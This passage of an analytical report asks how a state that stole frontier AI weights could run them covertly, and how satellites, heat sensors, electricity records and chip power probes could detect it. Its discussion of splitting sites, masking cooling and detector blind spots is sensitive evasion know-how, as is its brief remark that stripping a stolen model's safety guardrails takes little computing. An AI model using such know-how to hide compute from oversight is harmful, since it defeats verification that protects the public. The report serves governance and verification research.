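| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |

Infobae's figure of about 140 kW for a GB200 rack helps explain the difference. The rack has 72 chips, so each accounts for about 1.9 kW, which is more than an H100 needs. But each chip does two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the power per H100-equivalent is only about 0.8 kW. The newer chips use less energy per operation, and the processors, switches and cooling parts around them support more computing. Recent sites are not always efficient by this measure. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2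 chips, which need roughly two thirds as much power as an H100 with the surrounding equipment included, but also do only about two thirds as much arithmetic, so their power per H100-equivalent is about the same as the older H100's.

OpenAI's 100,000 chips for Astra would fill about 1,390 racks and draw about 190 MW. This is the same power as the 145,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation, but the Astra chips would provide about 70% more computing capacity. An observer who knew a site's power but not its chips could therefore misjudge its capacity by a wide margin.

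The margin is even wider for the number of agents. If a GB300 chip draws about as much power as a GB200 chip, the benchmark results Vaughan reported imply about 35 watts per agent on a GB300 and 900 on an H200. Part of that difference comes from Nvidia's tuning, but a thief with new racks could still run many agents on little power.

A thief in China might not have the newest racks. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. About 2.7 million were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, and most of the rest came from Huawei. Many of these chips do less arithmetic per watt, so a deployment that used them could need more than 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent. For some of the modified Nvidia chips, part of that penalty arises only because measuring in H100-equivalents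 understates their value for inference.

### Heat, floor space and the full comparison

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, so the cooling system has to remove an amount of heat about equal to the IT power. Pumps, chillers, fans and power-supply losses add to the site's total consumption. Epoch AI typically finds that a site's total power capacity is about 1.3 times its IT power, and Infobae's estimate uses a factor of 1.5. At Epoch's ratio, a deployment of 10,000 H100s with an IT power of 13 MW would need a connection of about 17 MW. That is enough for about 17,000 American homes, by Epoch's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about a million.

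Koopmanschap and Barten give the space needed for two of the four sizes. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre air-conditioned container, which companies sell ready-made and which has a floor area of about 30 square metres. Ten thousand need roughly 2,000 square metres, a little over a quarter of a football pitch. These figures imply 0.2 to 0.3 square metres per H100-equivalent, so a thousand would need 200 to 300 square metres, about the size of a tennis court.

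At the same density, 0.2 square metres per H100-equivalent, a site with 100,000 of them needs roughly 20,000 square metres, and the Grok 4 cluster, with about 145,000, needs roughly 29,000. A data centre this large is normally a campus, with land around the buildings for substations, cooling equipment and roads. Meta's Eagle Mountain site is a comparable example, with 151,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch found strong evidence in satellite images that two of the site's buildings were operating.

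Newer racks can take up much less floor space. One GB200 rack, a cabinet about the size of a large wardrobe, counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. The smallest deployment would fill a little more than half of one rack, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 56. The cooling equipment, which is one of the things analysts look for in satellite images, does not shrink in proportion because it has to match the heat the racks produce.

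The table below lists the four deployments alongside the two training runs. Each deployment's lower power figure is for GB200 racks, and the higher one is for H100 servers. The last column compares each deployment with the 145,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation.

| Case | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cooling load | Floor area | Duration | Training chips per deployed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
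| Smallest deployment | 100 | 0.08–0.13 MW | 0.08–0.13 MW | 30 m² (one container) | Open-ended | 1,450 |
| Second deployment | 1,000 | 0.8–1.3 MW | 0.8–1.3 MW | 200–300 m² | Open-ended | 145 |
| Third deployment | 10,000 | 8–13 MW | 8–13 MW | 2,000 m² (one building) | Open-ended | 14 |
| Largest deployment | 100,000 | 80–130 MW | 80–130 MW | 20,000 m² (small campus) | Open-ended | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 run | 145,000 | 190 MW | 190 MW | 29,000 m² (campus) | 100 days | – |
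| GPT-6 Astra run | 250,000 | 190 MW | 190 MW | About a quarter of the Abilene campus | 90–120 days | – |

With the Astra run as the yardstick, the ratios would be 2,500, 250, 25 and 2.5 to one.

Repeating the Grok 4 training run at the same 40% use would take almost 400 years on 100 H100-equivalents, 40 years on 1,000, four years on 10,000, and about 145 days on 100,000, the largest deployment. A state that can hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place could therefore train a frontier model in secret, provided it had the data and the engineers, and so would have less need to steal one.

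Older models took far less computing to train. CSIS estimates that GPT-4 was trained on a cluster of about 25,000 A100 chips. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s. The third deployment is about as large as this cluster, which produced the leading model of 2023.

A training run is large but ends after a few months, while a deployment continues for as long as the thief finds it useful. This gives outsiders more chances to notice the deployment the longer it runs. Epoch estimates that the Grok 4 training run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A deployment of 10,000 H100s under similar load would use as much in just under three years.

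Epoch puts the cost of building Eagle Mountain at 5 billion dollars, or about 33,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. At that price, the four deployments would cost about 3 million, 33 million, 330 million and 3.3 billion dollars to build. A government could pay for the first two out of an ordinary agency budget. A thief who has to buy chips through smugglers would probably pay more.

### One cluster or many copies

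Training depends on fast links between chips. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through a different share of the training text and calculates how it would adjust every weight. All the groups then average their adjustments and update their copies so that they start the next step from identical weights, which means one slow group can hold up all the others.

Each training step for a model with a trillion weights produces a trillion adjustments, or 2 terabytes of data at two bytes each. If the developer split the cluster between two cities and took one step every ten seconds, each half would have to send the other about 1.6 terabits a second for the whole run. Developers therefore put the chips on one campus or on sites with very fast connections between them.

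Copies of a model that only run inference do not exchange weight updates, because their weights do not change. Each copy needs fast links among its own chips, but different copies can run in different places and on different kinds of chips, such as old servers in one building and new racks in another.

Each copy of the model receives and sends mostly text, which takes little bandwidth. By the earlier estimate, a deployment of 10,000 H100-equivalents generates at most about 190 billion tokens a day, or 2.2 million a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 70 megabits a second. DeepSeek's service processed 3.6 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, input and output together would come to a little over 300 megabits a second, which a good household fibre connection can carry.

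*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes enforcing a ban on large training runs by limiting communication between groups of chips. Inspectors would let the chips within each group of, for example, 128 communicate quickly but would restrict the group's connection to the outside. That connection could carry the tokens for inference but not the adjustments for training. DeepSeek spread each answer-generating copy of its model over 144 chips, which is close to the size of one such group. About 70 copies of that size could run on 10,000 H100s.

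A deployment's power use and floor area can therefore be split across several sites. A thief could put 10,000 H100-equivalents in one building of 2,000 square metres or divide them among ten sites, each the size of a tennis court. An observer who found one of the smaller sites would not learn how many others there were. But each site would need its own power supply, maintenance, guards and copy of the stolen weights. More people would know about the project, and someone could steal the weights from the thief. Very small sites also could not use the large batches that make a mixture-of-experts model efficient to run.

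Training is also becoming easier to divide. Developers can let each site take many steps on its own before the sites average their results, or can compress the adjustments before sending them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Partly for this reason, they consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centres. CSIS says that China is reportedly already training models across several data centres, but that the approach would need technical breakthroughs. For now, dividing a frontier training run takes special engineering and probably reduces efficiency, whereas operators routinely divide inference.

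### Where the gap closes

Running a model can take more chips than training it if enough people use it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and around a billion users. During that year the company split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference. If that split still held at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents served users, six times as many as in the Grok 4 calculation.

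That is about 1,150 users per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a thief would need about 260,000 H100-equivalents to serve 300 million people, and the largest of the four deployments could serve about 115 million. The rate is only a rough guide, because many of OpenAI's users ask few questions and some get answers from smaller models than the one a thief would choose to steal. On the other hand, DeepSeek ran its whole public service on about 1,800 chips in February 2025, so a careful operator with a more modest model could manage with far fewer chips.

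Further training of the stolen model is a more likely reason for a covert project to grow. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. A thief might do this to improve the model at hacking or research, or to keep up with the original developer's next release. Generating the attempts is inference, and only adjusting the weights is training in the narrow sense.

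DeepSeek's figures suggest that generating an attempt takes about as much chip time as training on it. Training on a token takes about six operations for each weight the model uses, so a chip with the speed of an H100 at 40% use could train R1 on about 1,800 tokens a second. The servers that generated DeepSeek's answers produced about 1,850 tokens a second per chip. However, DeepSeek's conversations were short. Agents with long histories generate tokens more slowly and have to wait while programs run, and developers may discard many attempts without training on them. Inference could therefore take most of the chip time for agent tasks.

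Much of this work can be split across sites, as ordinary inference can. Separate sites can generate the attempts and send only the text and scores to a central cluster, which adjusts the weights and sends out new copies. That cluster needs fast internal links, but it can be much smaller than one for a full training run. A site that only generates attempts would be hard to distinguish from one that serves users.

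The number of chips a thief would need depends on how much further training the thief wants to do. Removing safety guardrails takes very little computing. Training that used a tenth of the operations in the Grok 4 run would keep 10,000 H100-equivalents busy for about five months at 40% use, and longer if slow text generation lowered that percentage. Epoch AI expects developers to put more computing into post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. If they do, a thief who wanted to match them would also need more chips.

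Automated research could close the gap completely, because the agents' experiments need their own chips. The research half of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have been another 870,000 H100-equivalents. A state could benefit from a much smaller programme, but even with the stolen weights it would still need chips for the experiments. The more it wanted to develop its own new models, the closer its computing needs would come to those of a frontier laboratory.

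## What satellites and heat sensors could see

Satellite images would probably reveal a deployment of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if its owner made no effort to hide it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or an office block, and at 100 almost nothing unusual is visible. Such images can help locate a site, but they show little about what the chips are doing and nothing about which model they run.

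### What a data centre looks like from above

Ordinary satellite images record visible and near-infrared light. Their resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, enough to show that someone has cleared a field. Machinery around a building becomes recognisable at about 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst. Small fans on a roof become distinct only at 30 centimetres or better. Commercial suppliers charge about 15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

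Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top. The second is backup generators, which form rows of narrow boxes along the building. The third is a substation, which connects the site to the grid and looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, though in China a building often covers it. A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead.

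The cooling equipment is the best clue to how much power a site uses, because it has to remove about as much heat as the chips produce. Analysts need to identify the type of equipment before they can estimate power use from it. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that blows outside air over coils, usually with many small fans. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans, each several metres across.

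### One site from bare ground to full operation

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks a campus in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Land clearing for the first two of its eight buildings began around the end of May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers. In an image from 26 September, it looked finished, with many cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe, which built the site, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch concluded that Building 1 became fully operational around the date of the image, 16 months after land clearing began.

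To estimate power, Epoch first counts the cooling units and then applies this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Abilene's chillers have 24 fans each. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

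Epoch then divides the IT power by the power per chip to get the number of chips. For Building 1, it estimates 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. That one building is a little larger than the largest of the four deployments.

Epoch estimated the total power of each Abilene building from six sources, including its cooling equipment, its chips and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. This is higher than the 103 MW figure because it includes cooling and electrical losses.

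The images were less useful for working out when the later buildings started operating. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars outside than the first two. On 22 April, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which matched only Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch put the start of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May. It dated Buildings 5 and 6 from an Oracle earnings call. Oracle had given no date for the last two, so Epoch assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had. A covert project would make no such announcements, so an analyst would have to accept wider margins of error.

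### How far off the estimates can be

The real capacity of a cooling unit can be as much as double or as little as half what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the model's estimates with other figures, such as those based on the number of chips, the estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures. It also calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so the model may be less accurate on an unfamiliar site.

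A Google data centre in Omaha provided one of the best checks of the model. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on one building, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the IT power of each building there as only 79 MW. Operators may install spare towers or run them below their rated capacity, so estimating cooling capacity accurately does not guarantee an accurate figure for IT power.

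The same site shows how little a building's exterior reveals about the chips inside. Epoch gives all three finished buildings an IT power of 79 MW, but estimates that the first holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000. The estimates differ because Epoch knows which chips Google had when each building opened. An analyst looking at a covert site would first have to find out who supplied the chips and when.

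Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 megawatts. An analyst could use estimates this rough to tell a large campus from a small one, but not to count the chips.

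Some large data centers have no obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans outside, yet Epoch says that one of these buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At roughly two thirds of an H100 each, 20,000 Trainium2 chips would equal about 13,000 H100s. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. For now, it is an exception to the idea that heat always reveals a site of this size, even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything.

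### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Measuring a known data centre is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch usually starts with a lead from the news, a company announcement, a database or a social media post. After reading in the New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because the site looked like an Amazon one in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

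Permits also help locate data centres, because American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. *Business Insider* collected generator permits from every US state and identified 1,240 data centre sites, according to *American Data Centers* (2025). Epoch uses permits to find addresses, floor plans and generator capacity. Many countries publish fewer of these documents than the United States, and a government that wanted secrecy could withhold them.

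In November 2025, Epoch's map included about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

The 46% figure is not the chance that Epoch would find a covert site, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and many of the operators had announced their projects. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW. The three smaller deployments are below that size, and the fourth may be too.

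The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even the largest buildings can look too generic. For example, its study of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, includes an image from May 2024, five months before the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre there. The image shows fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that would have identified the project as a data centre.

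Images became much more informative once analysts knew the location. Khazna claimed in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show a hall's interior layout. Because suppliers keep old images, an analyst who receives a tip years later can still look for this evidence. A site in an existing building may have no such construction history.

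### Clymer's classifier

Searching a whole country would require software to sort through images of many buildings. The Federation of American Scientists says automated detection is mostly conceptual so far, but it has had at least one small test. Joshua Clymer's program *Data Center Classifier* (2025) uses satellite images to judge whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

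The misses are weak evidence about small sites in general. A program that detects half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. The third deployment would fall in that range if it used GB200 racks, since it would draw only about 8 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites that large. If there were 10, a program with a true detection rate of 75% would have had about a 6% chance of finding them all. If there were 100, even a program with a rate of 97% would have had only about a 5% chance. They also give no false-alarm rate, and a program that labels too many buildings as data centres can easily find all the real ones.

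Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, at about 1 kilowatt each, rests on this single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection at this scale is possible, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. Analysts might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than are publicly known.

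### The four deployments without concealment

A threshold near 10 MW has support beyond Clymer's results. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the cooling equipment that different sites need with what ordinary American buildings have. The table below gives their figures for the three smaller deployments, with Abilene as a guide to the largest.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
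|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two to six indoor cooling units with outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units on 43% of buildings |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 10,000 | An array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones |
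| 100,000 | Long rows of chillers or towers, comparable to one Abilene building | Far more than an ordinary building needs |

The condensers on the smallest deployment's container look like those of any shop or small office, so an analyst who saw it would have no reason to examine it further.

A site running 1,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 1 MW of heat. One or two air-cooled chillers of the kind used at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices would be enough, since each has a capacity of a few hundred tons (one ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). The chillers would look slightly odd beside a building the size of a tennis court, but not beside a larger one.

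Cooling towers on the scale that 10,000 H100-equivalents need make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such an array anomalous on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The rarity of towers on small buildings supports this less than it seems to. The US Energy Information Administration's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) confirms that about 3% of the country's smaller commercial buildings have them, but that is still around 175,000 buildings. An observer would therefore have to identify the site by the size of the array, not the presence of a tower.

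The operator could also avoid cooling towers by using air-cooled chillers, as Abilene does for buildings ten times as powerful. About ten chillers of 300 tons each could cool the 10,000 H100-equivalents. A person looking closely would still notice ten large chillers around a fairly small hall, but a program trained to look for cooling towers might miss them.

The largest deployment would need a campus and a substation, and in most countries new ones would attract attention. The main problem is telling the site apart from other large ones. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and might even confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

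Aircraft and drones can photograph buildings from the side and capture details a few centimetres across. But they can photograph only the outside, and a state can keep them out of its airspace. Satellites can pass overhead without permission, so they are the more realistic tool against a foreign government. These signs all apply differently to underground or underwater sites.

### What heat images add

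A building with chillers on the roof may be empty, half full or running at capacity. Thermal sensors can help show which, because they record the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre in use might stand out by staying within a narrow temperature range all day, since its chips and cooling run constantly. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating.

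The best-known satellite example is a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu (2025), a London company that sells such images, published it in a press release. Bitcoin mines are data centres whose computers compete to solve numerical puzzles for bitcoin. The chillers, transformers and electrical yards had distinct heat signatures, and SatVu said these showed which parts of the site were active. The release gives no power readings from the site, so readers cannot check how closely the heat matched power use.

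The image was also older than the release suggested. In December 2025, SatVu described it as showing "near-real-time" activity, but HotSat-1, the satellite that took it, operated only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the satellite's camera had failed and that the company had nothing in orbit when it released the image. SatVu therefore could not have checked a suspicious site for about two years.

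SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. SatVu's *First light real insight* reports that one of the satellite's first images showed a Cuban refinery operating again before anyone had publicly acknowledged the restart. An analyst would want to know something similar about a suspected data centre. But the refinery claim is again the company's own account, and a refinery is a very large source of heat.

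The sensor's resolution limits the detail it can capture at smaller sites. One thermal pixel covers about 12 square metres, more than 130 times the area of a pixel in a photograph with 30-centimetre resolution. A 2,000-square-metre hall would fill about 160 pixels, a building with 1,000 H100-equivalents would fill 16 to 25, and a container would fill two or three. The container, the smallest deployment, would appear as a warm spot with no recognisable shape.

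Thermal satellites also pick up heat from things other than data centres. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that earlier HotSat-1 images showed large car parks heated by the Las Vegas sun and the heat trails behind locomotives. Night images avoid much of the sun's effect, but hospitals, bakeries and cold stores also run at night. Cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light, despite the claim in SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that the company's monitoring works regardless of weather.

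Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres. Covering a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 scenes, so thermal images are better for watching places already under suspicion than for searching. The company hopes to photograph sites more often, and *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a future constellation of satellites could allow up to 20 visits a day. Frequent images would show whether a site ran constantly or only during working hours.

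Even perfect thermal images could not show what the chips were computing, because 10 MW of bitcoin mining gives off as much heat as 10 MW of inference. A viewer who did not know who owned the bitcoin mine at Rockdale could have mistaken it for an AI data centre. In *High res high confidence real world thermal intelligence*, SatVu itself recommends combining a series of heat images with other data to identify the type of activity.

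### Why false alarms matter

Suppose one building in the United States secretly holds 1,000 H100-equivalents, draws about 1 MW and has ordinary chillers. A foreign state is unlikely to run a stolen model in the US, but the country publishes unusually good statistics about its buildings. EIA's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021) estimates the number of commercial buildings at 5,918,000, based on a survey of 6,436. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also cite the 2018 survey, report that about 3% have central chillers. The share was nearly the same in the previous survey, which put chillers in 163,000 of 5,557,000 buildings in 2012 (EIA, 2015), or 2.9%.

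Now imagine a detector that always recognises the secret site but is wrong about 1% of the other buildings with chillers. The number of false alarms is:

5,918,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 1,800

If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of roughly 178,000 buildings, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the building running the stolen model, the chance that any particular alarm was correct would be less than 0.1%. Reducing the false alarms to one would require an error rate of about one in 178,000. The 1% rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a false-alarm rate for sites this small. A real detector might also miss the right building, since Clymer's program missed every small site in its sample.

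The size of the building could narrow the search. A purpose-built site for 1,000 H100-equivalents would cover only 200 to 300 square metres, and few buildings that small have chillers. Subtracting the larger size groups from the 2012 total leaves about 16,000 buildings with chillers below 10,000 square feet (930 square metres). With the same error rate, the detector would flag about 160 of them. Size helps only if the chips have a building to themselves. If they occupy one floor of a large office, investigators would have to check the full list, and factories, which the survey does not cover, would make it longer.

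An intelligence agency could still use a list of 1,800 buildings. Recent high-resolution images cost a few hundred to several thousand dollars each, so a closer look at every building would cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. But better photographs of a chiller would not reveal what it cools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers satellite and infrared images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but a state hiding a stolen model would be very unlikely to let inspectors in.

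A second test that was also wrong 1% of the time would leave only about 18 false alarms on the list, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Thermal images would probably leave more, because a hospital flagged for its large chillers would also look suspicious for running them all night. A test based on something other than cooling, such as how a building's electricity use changes over a day, would be more likely to make different mistakes.

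## What electricity records and network traffic could show

An office or a school uses much less electricity at night, while AI chips with a queue of work run at the same rate day and night. Electricity records can therefore rule out many buildings that have large chillers for other reasons, but not other businesses that run around the clock. A government hiding a stolen model can also usually keep its grid data from outsiders. Network traffic is a weaker sign, because an ordinary office internet connection could carry all the text that 30,000 agents write.

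### A high, flat load

Electricity companies record how much power each large customer uses, often every 15 minutes or every hour. An analyst looking for hidden chips would search these records for a load that is high and nearly constant. Engineers measure this steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

An office that draws 1 MW for 12 hours and 0.3 MW for the other 12 has a load factor of 65%. A site running AI agents day and night would have a load factor close to 100%.

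Many other customers have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten list crypto mines, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. They cite a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim for the number of data centres. The table below compares the four deployments with these customers, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Load | Data centres worldwide above that load | Other customers with a similar load |
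|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or 24-hour operations |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 335–30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Crypto mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | No estimate | Large crypto mines, smelters, chip factories |

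Pilz and Heim did not estimate the number of data centres above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put it between 1,325 and 30,000, but the lower limit should be 335, the low end of Pilz and Heim's range for data centres above 10 MW. That range is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the study missed some Chinese data centres and some that companies run for themselves. Operators have also built many more since 2023.

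Crypto mines are the closest match for the two larger deployments. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. The load of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore not be unusual for an American crypto mine.

The worldwide counts matter less in a small country. If only ten customers there draw more than 10 MW around the clock, an analyst with the records could investigate each one. Investigating every customer with a steady load of 0.1 MW would be infeasible almost anywhere. The United States, for example, has millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and steady loads of that size are common among them.

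Koopmanschap and Barten expect electricity records and satellite images together to narrow the list more than either would alone. A cold store would remain on it, because it has a lot of cooling equipment and uses power all night.

### Who holds the records

The company that bills a site has its meter readings, and the grid operator has measurements from the substations that supply large customers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that analysts need the electricity company's cooperation to use such data. If a state runs a stolen model on its own territory, that company is likely to belong to the state or obey its orders. A foreign intelligence agency would then have to break into the company's systems or recruit one of its employees. A site that generates its own electricity might not appear in the records.

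Electricity records would be more useful if the thief put the chips in a third country. The local government might not know about the project and could agree to search its grid data when an ally asked. It would still need some reason to suspect one customer with steady power use more than the others.

### How training and inference differ over a day

During training, thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines how these swings can disturb a grid. It notes that inference may synchronise smaller groups of servers, which would make the swings smaller. Training also pauses from time to time to save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the half-trained weights. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*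 (2026) describes sharp changes in load as computation stops for a checkpoint and then quickly returns to full power.

When one training job runs across several campuses, their power use rises and falls together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how this pattern appears at separate substations in the data that grid operators collect. An operator could use the pattern to link two distant sites. This method would not link ten sites running copies of a stolen model only for inference, because the copies do not synchronize with each other.

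The load from inference usually rises and falls with user activity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the effects of AI on power systems, describes pronounced daily and weekly patterns in this load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) used measurements from individual servers to simulate a whole facility, where requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. At a higher simulated utilisation of 80%, demand often reached the servers' capacity, and the load became steadier.

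Electricity use follows a daily cycle only if the chips have spare capacity at quiet times. A covert deployment that officials used as an office tool would probably show this cycle, so its load might resemble that of an ordinary office building. Agents that hacked or did research around the clock would produce a flat load, much like a training run or a crypto mine.

Training and inference look almost the same in hourly electricity records, even in typical commercial use. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.68% for a day of training and 92.28% for a day of inference, but a tool that generates artificial load profiles produced both figures, so the exact gap is unreliable. The rhythm of about one cycle a second in the load would be a better clue, but a billing meter that averages the load over 15 minutes doesn't show it.

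### Measuring power at the chip

Researchers have used faster measurements to tell kinds of work apart. They mostly want to help inspectors check that a country is keeping to an AI treaty, so they assume the inspectors can install equipment or rely on the chips' own readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. They trained a classifier on these samples to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip adjusts the weights, a step that inference lacks.

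In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip, and their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised training jobs when the classifier had not seen that kind of disguise before. The method also needs protected hardware, because an operator who controls the software could send false readings.

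Both studies were designed to catch an operator who disguises forbidden training as permitted work. For someone looking for a stolen model, inference is the suspicious activity. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would put inference in the same category as crypto mining. Gargiulo and Kulp's would recognise it as inference, but their tests do not show whether it still would if the operator disguised inference as non-AI work.

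Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. His program learned from recordings of the idle chip and of permitted inference. On a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

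The same program could in principle flag a stolen model in a data centre that had declared some other work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged every later sample of it as undeclared. However, he used a single small model, with 168 million weights, for all the AI work, so his results do not show whether replacing one model with another of similar design would trigger an alarm. The check also depends on honest recordings. An operator who trained a model during the recording period could prevent the program from flagging training later.

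### Measuring power at the building

A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that looks for the training rhythm in such a meter's readings. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. Because the rhythm of real training drifts, the program searches for a path from frame to frame that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around. The score of a path is:

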